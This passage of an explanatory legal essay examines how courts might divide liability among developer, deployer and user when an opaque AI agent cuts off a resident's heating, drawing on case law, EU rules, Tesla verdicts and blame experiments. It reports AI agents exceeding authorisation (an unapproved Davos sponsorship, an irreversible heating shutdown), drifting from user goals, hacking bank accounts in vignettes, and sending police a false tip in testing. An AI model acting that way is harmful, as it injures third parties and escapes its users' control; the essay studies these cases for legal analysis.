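However, the California court worried that hospital staff would protect one another by keeping quiet. Making them all liable gives anyone who knows what happened a reason to say so. The same pressure could not produce an explanation of an AI agent's behaviour if nobody has one, but it could still bring out the test results, the standing instructions and the version of the model that was running, which would let experts replay the decision.

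The relationship between the parties also differs. Ybarra had put himself in the care of people who were working together to treat him, whereas the resident deals with the manager but not with the developer, which may not know the building exists. Most American courts have limited the *Ybarra* rule to patients injured during treatment, and some have rejected it. A court that extended it to AI could reasonably begin with a deployer and a developer that had set up the service together, because they resemble a surgical team more than a developer and one of its thousands of anonymous customers do.

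### Two hunters and one pellet

In *Summers v Tice* (1948), decided by the same court, two quail hunters had both carelessly fired toward a companion. A pellet hit him in the eye, and he could not prove whose gun it came from. The court required each hunter to show that he had not fired that pellet. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

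In *Summers*, the companion had already proved that both men were careless, and the only question left was which of them had hit him. The resident cannot prove that the developer was careless, and the rule in *Summers* does not remove her need to prove it. The developer and the deployer also acted one after the other and did different things. If the developer trained the model badly and the deployer failed to set a minimum temperature, she would have stayed warm if either had done its job, so both caused her injury and she does not need a special rule. If the developer trained the model well, it did nothing wrong.

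Courts can sometimes apply a special rule even when the defendants acted one after another. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords allowed workers with a cancer caused by asbestos to recover from employers who had exposed them to it at different times, although medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. But each employer had carelessly created the same danger, and each exposure could have been enough alone, whereas bad training and a missing temperature limit are different faults that may cause harm only in combination.

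Alternative liability would suit a case with two agents. Suppose that one firm's agent managed the block's energy and another's managed its repairs, and both firms had carelessly let their agents switch off heating in occupied flats. If the log did not record which agent sent the command, the firms would be in much the same position as the hunters. Srinivasan (2026) warns that even a perfect log is useless for assigning responsibility unless something connects each agent to the party responsible for it. Where several developers' agents combine without direct human authorisation, Srinivasan suggests that legislators might presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible, and let that developer rebut the presumption. A victim would then at least know whom to sue, but the presumption could be hard on a developer whose agent gave a sensible instruction that another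 firm's agent carried out badly.

### Connecting the carelessness to the cold

Suppose the resident proves that the developer released its model without a safety test that any careful developer would have run. She must still prove that running the test would have prevented her harm. The model might have passed, or the developer might have released it despite a failure. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the opacity of AI models will often make causation very difficult to prove, and he treats that difficulty as a reason to drop the requirement of fault.

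Ramakrishnan replies that American judges often relax the rules on causation for claimants who have strong evidence of carelessness. For example, if a manufacturer fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded it. If a developer knew its model neglected people's comfort and did not tell the deployer, a court could likewise presume that the deployer would have set a minimum temperature had it known.

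In another case he relies on, *Zuchowicz v United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed double the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could show directly that the excess had caused the disease. The court held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

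*Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan also cites, is the most useful precedent for the resident. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw it happen, so their family could not prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. California's highest court required the motel to prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. It observed that a lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel's carelessness had removed both the protection and the evidence. A deployer that kept no proper records of what its agent did could face the same criticism.

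Herbosch compares the problem to medical negligence, where doctors may be unable to say whether a patient would have recovered with the right treatment. Replays could make the comparison more exact by measuring the risk. Suppose the agent turned off the heating in 20 of 100 replays, and a properly trained version did so in five. The bad training would then account for 15 of the 20 failures, or 75% of the risk, so it more likely than not caused the harm. If the agent had failed only eight times, the bad training would account for three of the eight failures, or 37.5%. Under the ordinary rule, the resident would then get nothing from the developer. Some American courts award a patient damages in proportion to the chance that the doctor's mistake took away, and on that approach she would get 37.5% of her loss, or $337,500. However, only the developer can produce a properly trained version of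 its model, so she would probably need a court order to get these figures.

### The new European rules

The European Union has put several of these devices into one statute, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). Its 1985 predecessor made manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for injuries caused by defective products, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product even if the customer only uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Matthias's lift manufacturer would therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that he could not have predicted what his lift would learn.

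If the resident lived in an EU country, she could sue the deployer as the manufacturer of the heating service. She could also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a component, if a defect in the model made the service defective. She could not sue the manager under the directive, because he only used the product.

She would begin with Article 9, which lets the court order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they hold once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The log and her medical records should provide that. The order must be proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. It can also require a company to present technical evidence in a form that people can understand.

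Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lightens it with presumptions. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. Hypothermia is a typical result when a heating service cuts off the heat, so a resident who has established the defect may not need further proof that it caused the hypothermia.

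Another presumption in Article 10 is meant for opaque systems. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal role even after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, she only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The preamble gives AI as an example and says that the claimant need not explain why the system makes proof hard. The presumption will probably help claimants more in some countries than in others. It will make a large difference where they normally have to prove their case to near-certainty, but less in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

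The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control, although member states can limit this defence. A model's opacity does not by itself establish the defence, because people can discover that an agent leaves rooms too cold without being able to explain why.

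The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. A heating service launched in summer 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which are unclear about software, unless its maker later modifies it substantially. If a country misses the deadline, the resident cannot enforce the directive against a private company in that country's courts. Judges there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that might not give her the new presumptions.

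The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to cover more. That directive would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that merely use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim against the manager therefore depends on national law, as does a claim by a shop whose stock an agent ruined or a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected.

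### Comparing the grounds for a claim

The resident could try four legal grounds against the two companies. They differ mainly in what she would have to prove.

| Ground | What she must prove | Against the deployer | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused her injury | Fairly strong if there was no working minimum temperature | Hard without evidence about training or testing |
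| Product liability | A defect that caused her injury | Strong under the new EU rules; uncertain in the United States | Strong only if the model itself was defective |
| Vicarious liability | An act by the agent that would be a legal wrong if a person had done it | Possible if a court treats the agent like an employee | Weaker, because the agent was doing the deployer's work |
| Strict liability | That the agent's act caused her injury | Very strong, but only if a legislature or court adopts such a rule for agents | The same |

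Ramakrishnan and Herbosch both think that ordinary law works better for AI than many scholars suppose. When courts judge a car's design, they look at the maker's policies, the decision to release the car and the accident rate, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason they could not judge a model the same way. Herbosch argues that legal writers exaggerate how unpredictable AI is, and that the type of output is generally foreseeable. He was writing in 2025 about systems built for specific tasks. His point still holds for an agent that can only adjust the heating, but it is less convincing for agents that can use any tool they find, as those in the Hugging Face attack did.

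Herbosch and Ramakrishnan disagree about product liability. American law is strictest on manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. Herbosch would put inadequate training data in this category, so the resident would not have to show that a safer design was available. Ramakrishnan thinks that a model's bad behaviour is probably not a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model shares it. Ramakrishnan's reading seems more natural. Even under Herbosch's approach, the resident would have to show that the data were inadequate, which is the kind of fact that is hard to prove when a model is opaque.

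American courts have not resolved whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida held that a chatbot was, but the parties agreed to settle before an appeal court could consider the question. Ramakrishnan also points out that product liability applies only when someone sells or distributes a product, so it would not cover an agent that escaped from a developer's own tests and attacked another company. He prefers negligence law mainly because it covers every careless act that foreseeably risks physical harm.

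Vicarious liability would require a court to decide whether the agent had behaved badly, and Ramakrishnan objects that this is the wrong question. In one example, a model wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible for a user because it relied on a faulty database that its developer had supplied. The model may have done nothing unreasonable, so the developer would escape vicarious liability even though the developer was at fault. The resident's claim could fail for the same reason if the agent had relied on a broken sensor that showed her flat as empty. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could find a human standard for judging many agents, but this is less of a problem in her case because a caretaker is an obvious comparison.

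Vicarious liability does have one advantage, which is that it could fill a gap in negligence law that Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem". People generally have a duty to take care not to injure others physically, but seldom a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. Suppose the agent had tried to save its user money by tricking the resident into giving up her savings. A person who did that would be liable for fraud. The agent's careless developer might owe her nothing, because the developer did not intend the fraud and had no duty to protect her from financial loss. She could recover from the developer if courts treated the agent's fraud as a legal wrong and held the developer liable for it.

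Ramakrishnan prefers to close the gap by extending negligence. Developers would have a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be fraud, or another serious wrong, if a person did it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded outsiders. His approach would also cover those who could hardly count as the agent's employer, such as a testing firm that did its work badly. But the resident would again have to prove carelessness, which vicarious liability would not require of her.

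Weil is the main advocate of strict liability in this debate. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes that would make AI companies answer for what their systems do. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues elsewhere that negligence fails when a harm comes from behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He found no developer that had defended a dangerously misbehaving model by saying its behaviour was impossible to predict, and he thinks this defence would invite punitive damages. His answer is good where the danger was large and known, but it does not help someone hurt by an agent whose developer reasonably thought the remaining risk was small.

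Ramakrishnan's objections to strict liability are strongest for very large harms and for deliberate misuse. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a model release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer release might save it from liability. He also worries that developers who had to pay for every misuse would make their models refuse harmless, socially beneficial requests about medicines or computer security.

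Both objections are weak against the resident's claim, because a loss of $900,000 will not bankrupt a large developer and nobody misused the agent. Ramakrishnan himself would consider strict liability for egregious malfunctions. Herbosch goes further when the victims never chose to rely on an agent. He calls strict liability necessary to give companies the right incentives, since these victims usually cannot prevent the harm and making them bear the loss does not make anyone more careful. He would not apply it to deployers, and would instead judge their decision to rely on an agent by what the developer had told them. He suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost when an agent benefits society at large.

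The choice between a malfunction rule and strict liability matters most when the companies were careful. A malfunction rule lets the resident get her negligence claim to a jury, but she loses if the deployer and developer convince the jury that they took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability compensates her even if they did. She did not choose the agent and gained little or nothing from its savings, so she has a stronger claim to be spared the loss than the companies that profit from it. This argument is much less persuasive for a user who chose an experimental agent after a clear warning and lost only his own money.

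### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration wants to use liability to achieve much of what regulation might otherwise achieve. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing. A June executive order had directed the Department of Justice to prioritize cases against people who use agents for harmful purposes, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). The heating case falls outside that priority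 because nobody in it used an agent for a harmful purpose.

The threat of lawsuits works only if injured people can win them. Baker McKenzie says accountability generally falls on the people and companies behind an agent, and cites California's AB 316, under which claimants must still prove their case. Stanciuc reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. He also reports that it is unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it would be to blame. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December 2026) also finds that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

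Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, but that would not help the resident. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court on principles taken from product liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill goes furthest because, according to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Taken literally, Bessent's statement is closer to Trahan's draft than to the existing law he defends.

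Even generous liability rules might not achieve what the administration wants. Ramakrishnan has more faith in negligence law than most scholars of AI liability, but still calls for regulation before harm occurs. Part of the reason is that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating how their agents go wrong. Strict liability would not remove that disincentive, because claimants would still have to prove that the agent caused their injury, and their best evidence might be the developer's own research.

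## How have juries and ordinary people divided the blame?

Nearly all real cases about dividing blame between the maker and the user of an autonomous system concern cars. Few end in a published division of blame, because the companies often settle. In one case, a driver died when his Tesla hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph. The car was running on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, reports that the settlement terms are confidential.

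### A jury that gave percentages

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025), this was the first time Tesla had been held partly liable for the misuse of Autopilot.

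The jury valued the losses at $129 million: $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the Benavides side. Tesla owed 33% of each sum, or $23.1 million and $19.5 million (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee's share came to about $86 million, but he had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant. Tesla did not have to cover any part of McGee's share that he had not paid.

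The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. The percentages did not reduce this sum, so they determined less than a fifth of the total of about $243 million that Tesla was ordered to pay. The 33% is therefore an incomplete measure of the jury's view of Tesla.

Before the trial, McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). The claimants argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also said that Tesla had not warned drivers properly.

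After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn it, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also cited the jury's valuation of the losses, $20 million more than the claimants had asked for, as a sign that emotion had swayed the jurors.

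A jury does not explain its percentages, so nobody knows which of the claimants' arguments persuaded it. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for them, thought the punitive damages reflected Tesla's handling of the crash data. She said investigators had recovered deleted files showing that the car had detected the SUV but neither warned McGee nor braked. Tesla denied any cover-up and said the judge had found no bad faith before the trial. However, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data. If Cummings is right about the jurors, a jury may punish a company more for being unable to produce its agent's records than for producing embarrassing ones.

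It also mattered whether the victim was operating the system. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing. Like Angulo, the resident in the heating case had no part in operating the system. A manager who sued over damage to his own building would be in a position closer to McGee's.

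Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It argues that the verdict punishes a manufacturer for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that other manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out. That worry is fair for features that only reduce risk, but the claimants argued partly that Autopilot encouraged drivers to stop watching the road. The law can reasonably require a company that creates that risk to guard against it.

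The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in July 2026.

Two California juries had found for Tesla in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that in the later case, the claimants said Autopilot had made a car swerve suddenly, while Tesla's lawyer said somebody in the car must have turned the wheel. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Carrier Management (2023) that juries were "still really focused on the idea of a human in the driver's seat". The 2025 Florida verdict doesn't necessarily show that jurors had changed their minds, because the juries considered different questions. The later California jury only had to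 decide whether the steering had a manufacturing defect, while the Florida jury considered the design of the whole system and what Tesla had told its customers.

### A prosecution of the safety driver

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, and she was looking down shortly before the crash.

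A year later, the county prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another prosecutor's office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately and supervising its drivers poorly. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

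Criminal courts do not divide liability by percentage, so the prosecutors' choices left Vasquez with all the criminal liability, but she did not necessarily deserve all the blame. Uber settled a civil claim with Herzberg's relatives soon after the crash, and the prosecutor who declined to charge the company decided only that she saw no crime she could charge it with. Still, the case shows why writers on the moral crumple zone worry that the person nearest the machine will take too much of the blame.

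### From cars to agents

McGee and Vasquez each had a steering wheel and a brake in front of them. The manager in the heating case may have been asleep when the agent sent its command, and the service may have given him no way to stop it. The jury placed 67% of the responsibility on McGee, but he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and it would have little reason to give the manager as much. Many users of agents are more like a passenger in a driverless taxi, who chooses the destination while the company controls the rest.

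Tesla also trained the system, built it into a car and sold it, so it was both developer and deployer. Its 33% share therefore cannot show how a jury would divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer that were separate companies. Jurors know what careful driving looks like, often from experience, but few have supervised an AI agent that can use dozens of tools.

The claimants' arguments carry over to opaque AI agents better than the percentages of blame do. The three design changes they proposed would each have limited what Autopilot could do or what its driver could neglect. The jury could consider these changes without knowing why the software had failed to brake, as with the missing minimum temperature in the heating case.

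### Experiments with an agent that robs a bank

Psychologists can vary one fact at a time, which real cases don't allow. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Participants read about an AI system involved in hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and the humans had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

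In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking accounts. This resembles the heating case because the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose harmful means. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The next two experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who gave the instruction and who chose the crime.

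| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A human told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A human asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a human to hack accounts | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money and a human chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

The user's blame fell sharply when the AI chose the means, but it did not fall further when the AI also chose the goal. Participants judged humans more harshly than machines for the same decision. A human who chose to hack received a blame score of 94, while an AI that did so received 74. A human who had only asked for money still received about 50, although the request was lawful. This suggests that jurors could assign some blame to a manager even if his instruction was reasonable.

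The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer had skipped the security tests that might have revealed the danger, and the user had asked only for money. In the other, the developer had run the tests, seen that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors, and the user had ordered the hacking. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user compared with the earlier experiments, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed those of the AI.

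Participants gave the two developers similar ratings for causation and blame. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a company would not reduce its blame in a jury's eyes by avoiding tests so that it could plead ignorance. But the two users also behaved differently, and a malicious user may have drawn attention away from the developer who ignored the test results. A fairer test would have varied only the developer's behavior.

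In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had asked only for money a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25. Nobody had told participants that the ratings had to add up to a fixed total. The two groups were recruited separately and differed in average age by about eight years, which makes the comparison imperfect but seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

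A lawyer for the manager could use this result by describing every component of the heating service in detail. The result is much less useful as a guide to how blame ought to be divided. The user made the same request with the same knowledge of what would follow in both versions, so it is hard to see why dividing the machine into two parts should nearly halve the user's blame.

A court also could not use these ratings as shares of a loss, because it cannot order an AI to pay 74% of the resident's $900,000. Jurors who thought the AI was mainly to blame would have to divide the whole sum among the humans and companies. Carro and Lagnado did not ask participants to do that. Participants might have moved the AI's portion to its developer or its user.

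### The wish to punish a machine

In an older and larger survey, *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 US residents online about punishment. This was a year before ChatGPT made conversation with an AI common. Each participant read about a harmful act in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human. The AI, robot or human was either supervised or completely autonomous.

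On a scale from 0 to 3, participants gave the machines an average of 1.48 for responsibility and 1.42 for how much punishment they deserved, compared with 2.34 and 2.41 for humans. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing (0.54, against 1.92 for humans) but still deserved some punishment.

On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents tended to reject the ideas that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89), though they thought it might learn from its mistakes (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine could not pay compensation. A legislature that followed the public's wish to punish machines would therefore create a penalty that the same public expects to fail.

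Lima and colleagues also asked about the people and companies connected with each machine. When the machine was completely autonomous, participants held its supervisor less responsible and the others, such as the manufacturer, more responsible. If jurors still think this way, a company that advertises an agent as needing no supervision may be helping its customers' defence while increasing its own share of the blame.

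### Seeing a mind, or seeing no reason

People may blame an AI more, and the humans behind it less, if they think it has a mind. Joo reported this pattern in a 2024 study that Carro and Lagnado summarise. This would give companies a reason to present their agents as colleagues with personalities, particularly if a lawyer could later describe the harm as the agent's own decision. The survey by Lima and colleagues suggests that people can want to punish a machine without believing it has a mind, since respondents wanted to punish machines they thought were barely aware of anything.

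Other studies don't consistently show whether people blame humans or machines more. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than humans, a 2025 healthcare study that found little difference, and a farming experiment in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a company for the same decision. The setting seems to matter, so lawyers should be careful about applying results about a bank robbery to a case about a cold flat.

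Neither the five bank-hacking experiments nor the survey about punishment tested opacity. Carro and Lagnado deliberately told participants what each party had done, and in one version explained that the AI wanted money to gain influence over society. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the reasons participants gave concerned intention or foresight. Jurors in the heating case would know nothing about the agent's intention. They might pay more attention to the missing minimum temperature, or they might accept "nobody knows why" as a reason to blame nobody. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants why the agent had cut off the heating and the other half that investigators could not establish the reason.

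## How should the shares of developer, deployer and user be set?

Once a court decides that more than one party must pay the resident, it has to divide her $900,000 loss between them. American courts generally consider how risky each party's conduct was and how closely it was connected to the harm. Opacity mostly makes the connection harder to judge, particularly for the developer, because a court may not know how much the developer's training of the agent contributed to the cold flat.

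Legislators have given courts little guidance on how to set these shares. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes a 2026 Colorado law that covers certain discrimination claims about automated decisions. The law divides fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault but does not specify how to measure it. Four recent proposals by legal scholars give courts more guidance.

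### Who could prevent the harm, and who can pay

Many people and firms help to build and run an agent, and if a court looks for the most culpable one, each can blame the agent's autonomy. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that the ordinary law of agency could make this worse. Under that law, people's liability for someone acting on their behalf depends on how much they control that person, so a company could reduce its liability by failing to control its agent.

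Kolt would instead consider each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would look at what the party knew about the agent (for example, from safety tests), whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and what technical and financial means it had.

In the heating case, the deployer was best placed to prevent the harm. But if the developer is a large company and the deployer is a small one, the developer is much better able to pay.

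The objection is that Kolt's two criteria, the ability to prevent harm and resources, can point to different parties, as they do here, and Kolt does not explain how to weigh them. If wealth alone increased a party's share, a careful developer might have to pay for harm caused by a careless deployer, who would then have less reason to take care. One reply is that the ability to prevent harm could determine the shares, and resources could determine who covers the share of a party that cannot pay.

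Kolt's approach works well even when no one knows the inner cause, as long as the precaution lies outside the model, such as a minimum temperature. It works less well for training, because whether retraining would have helped depends on what was wrong with the model. Kolt also questions whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when agents are so unpredictable. Dropping that limit would spare the resident an argument about what the developer could have known, but it would bring the rule closer to strict liability.

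### Evidence from the agent's design

*Operational Agency* treats features of the agent as evidence about the people behind it. The goal it was built to pursue is evidence of their intent, its ability to predict consequences of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards of how much care they took. Claimants could obtain most of this evidence through ordinary court procedures by requesting the reward function (the rule that scored the model's behaviour in training), internal test reports, logged warnings and the design of any filters.

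The court would then draw a graph in which each person, company and AI agent is a point, and an arrow shows one of them influencing another. It would label each arrow with the type of influence, such as "control prompt" for a user's instruction. It would also give each arrow a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, based on the three kinds of evidence about that influence.

The paper's main example is an agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot would be heavy if the developer had rewarded it for gathering data quickly, the developer's own testers had seen it choose to copy protected material, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The user's arrow would be light, because the request was innocent and the user may not have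 known that other agents existed. If the user had told CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

In the heating case, three arrows would lead to the agent, from the deployer, the manager and the developer. The deployer's would be heavy because it gave the agent control of the heating without setting a minimum temperature. The manager's would probably be light. The developer's would depend on its records, and would also be heavy if its tests had shown the model neglecting people's comfort to meet a target.

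One problem is that a graph cannot produce percentages. Two judges could agree on every arrow and still disagree about whether one heavy arrow and one moderate arrow mean a 60/40 or an 80/20 split. The paper accepts that the judge or jury would have to settle the weights using evidence and expert testimony, and compares this to existing balancing tests. That is a fair answer, since juries routinely choose percentages with less help. But it weakens the paper's reply to the objection that more liability would discourage innovation. The paper argues that developers have more to fear from uncertainty than from clear standards, but a graph with disputed weights leaves a good deal of uncertainty.

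The paper suggests treating a developer as knowing about the risks described in its training data. A language model's training data may cover almost every danger that anyone has written about, including hypothermia, so without limits on this principle, hardly any harm would be unforeseeable. The paper says courts would have to set those limits.

When nobody knows the inner cause, the evidence about safeguards is the most useful of the three. The paper applies its method to a real accident in October 2023, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi's software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Investigators knew how the software had classified the crash, so they could trace the injury to a design choice. In the heating case, investigators know only that the agent sent the command. The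 reward function would show what the developer encouraged, but not necessarily what the model had learned to pursue.

*Operational Agency* admits that some new kinds of behaviour may be hard to trace to particular design choices. If a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behaviour and poor safeguards did not enable it, the paper finds no fault. The resident would then receive no compensation for the same injury.

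### Sorting cases by the log

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have a court start with how the user and the agent were working together when the harmful step occurred. Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains shared activity partly by how people's plans fit together. Yao uses Bratman's theory to find where the agent's actions departed from what the user had agreed to, without claiming that an AI agent really shares a plan with its user.

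Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. In joint planning, the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something that no longer serves the user's goal.

To tell joint planning from drift, and to decide whether the agent should have stopped to ask, a court would put four questions to the log:

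1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's stated subgoals or its actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Did the agent have permission to take that step?
4. Did it take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation, such as one that was irreversible or affected other people?

Yao discusses a newspaper report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had not authorised this, but sponsoring the event was a way to get there, so Yao classifies the case as joint planning. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The companies behind the agent may be liable because they let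 it make large financial commitments without asking.

Yao compares an AI agent's drift to an employee's abandoning a delivery to run a personal errand and causing an accident on the way. Lawyers call this a frolic, and the employer is not liable for it. The victim can still sue the employee, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao would therefore hold the developer strictly liable for designing an agent that could drift without checking back with its user.

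The heating case looks like joint planning. The manager set a goal, switching off the heating was an obvious way to save energy, and the agent had permission to do it. The agent did not ask for confirmation, although the command could injure somebody. Under Yao's approach, the manager would therefore avoid most of the loss, unless he had knowingly chosen a setting that let the agent take such steps by itself. The approach gives less guidance on how to divide the rest of the loss. In the Davos case, Yao says the developer, the deployer or whoever supplied the agent's tools might be liable, but does not set their shares.

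Under Yao's proposal, a user who controls less is liable for less, but liability moves to the companies that failed to limit the agent. This largely avoids Kolt's complaint about rules based on control. A user who switches off the safeguards after a clear and specific warning may also have to bear part of the loss.

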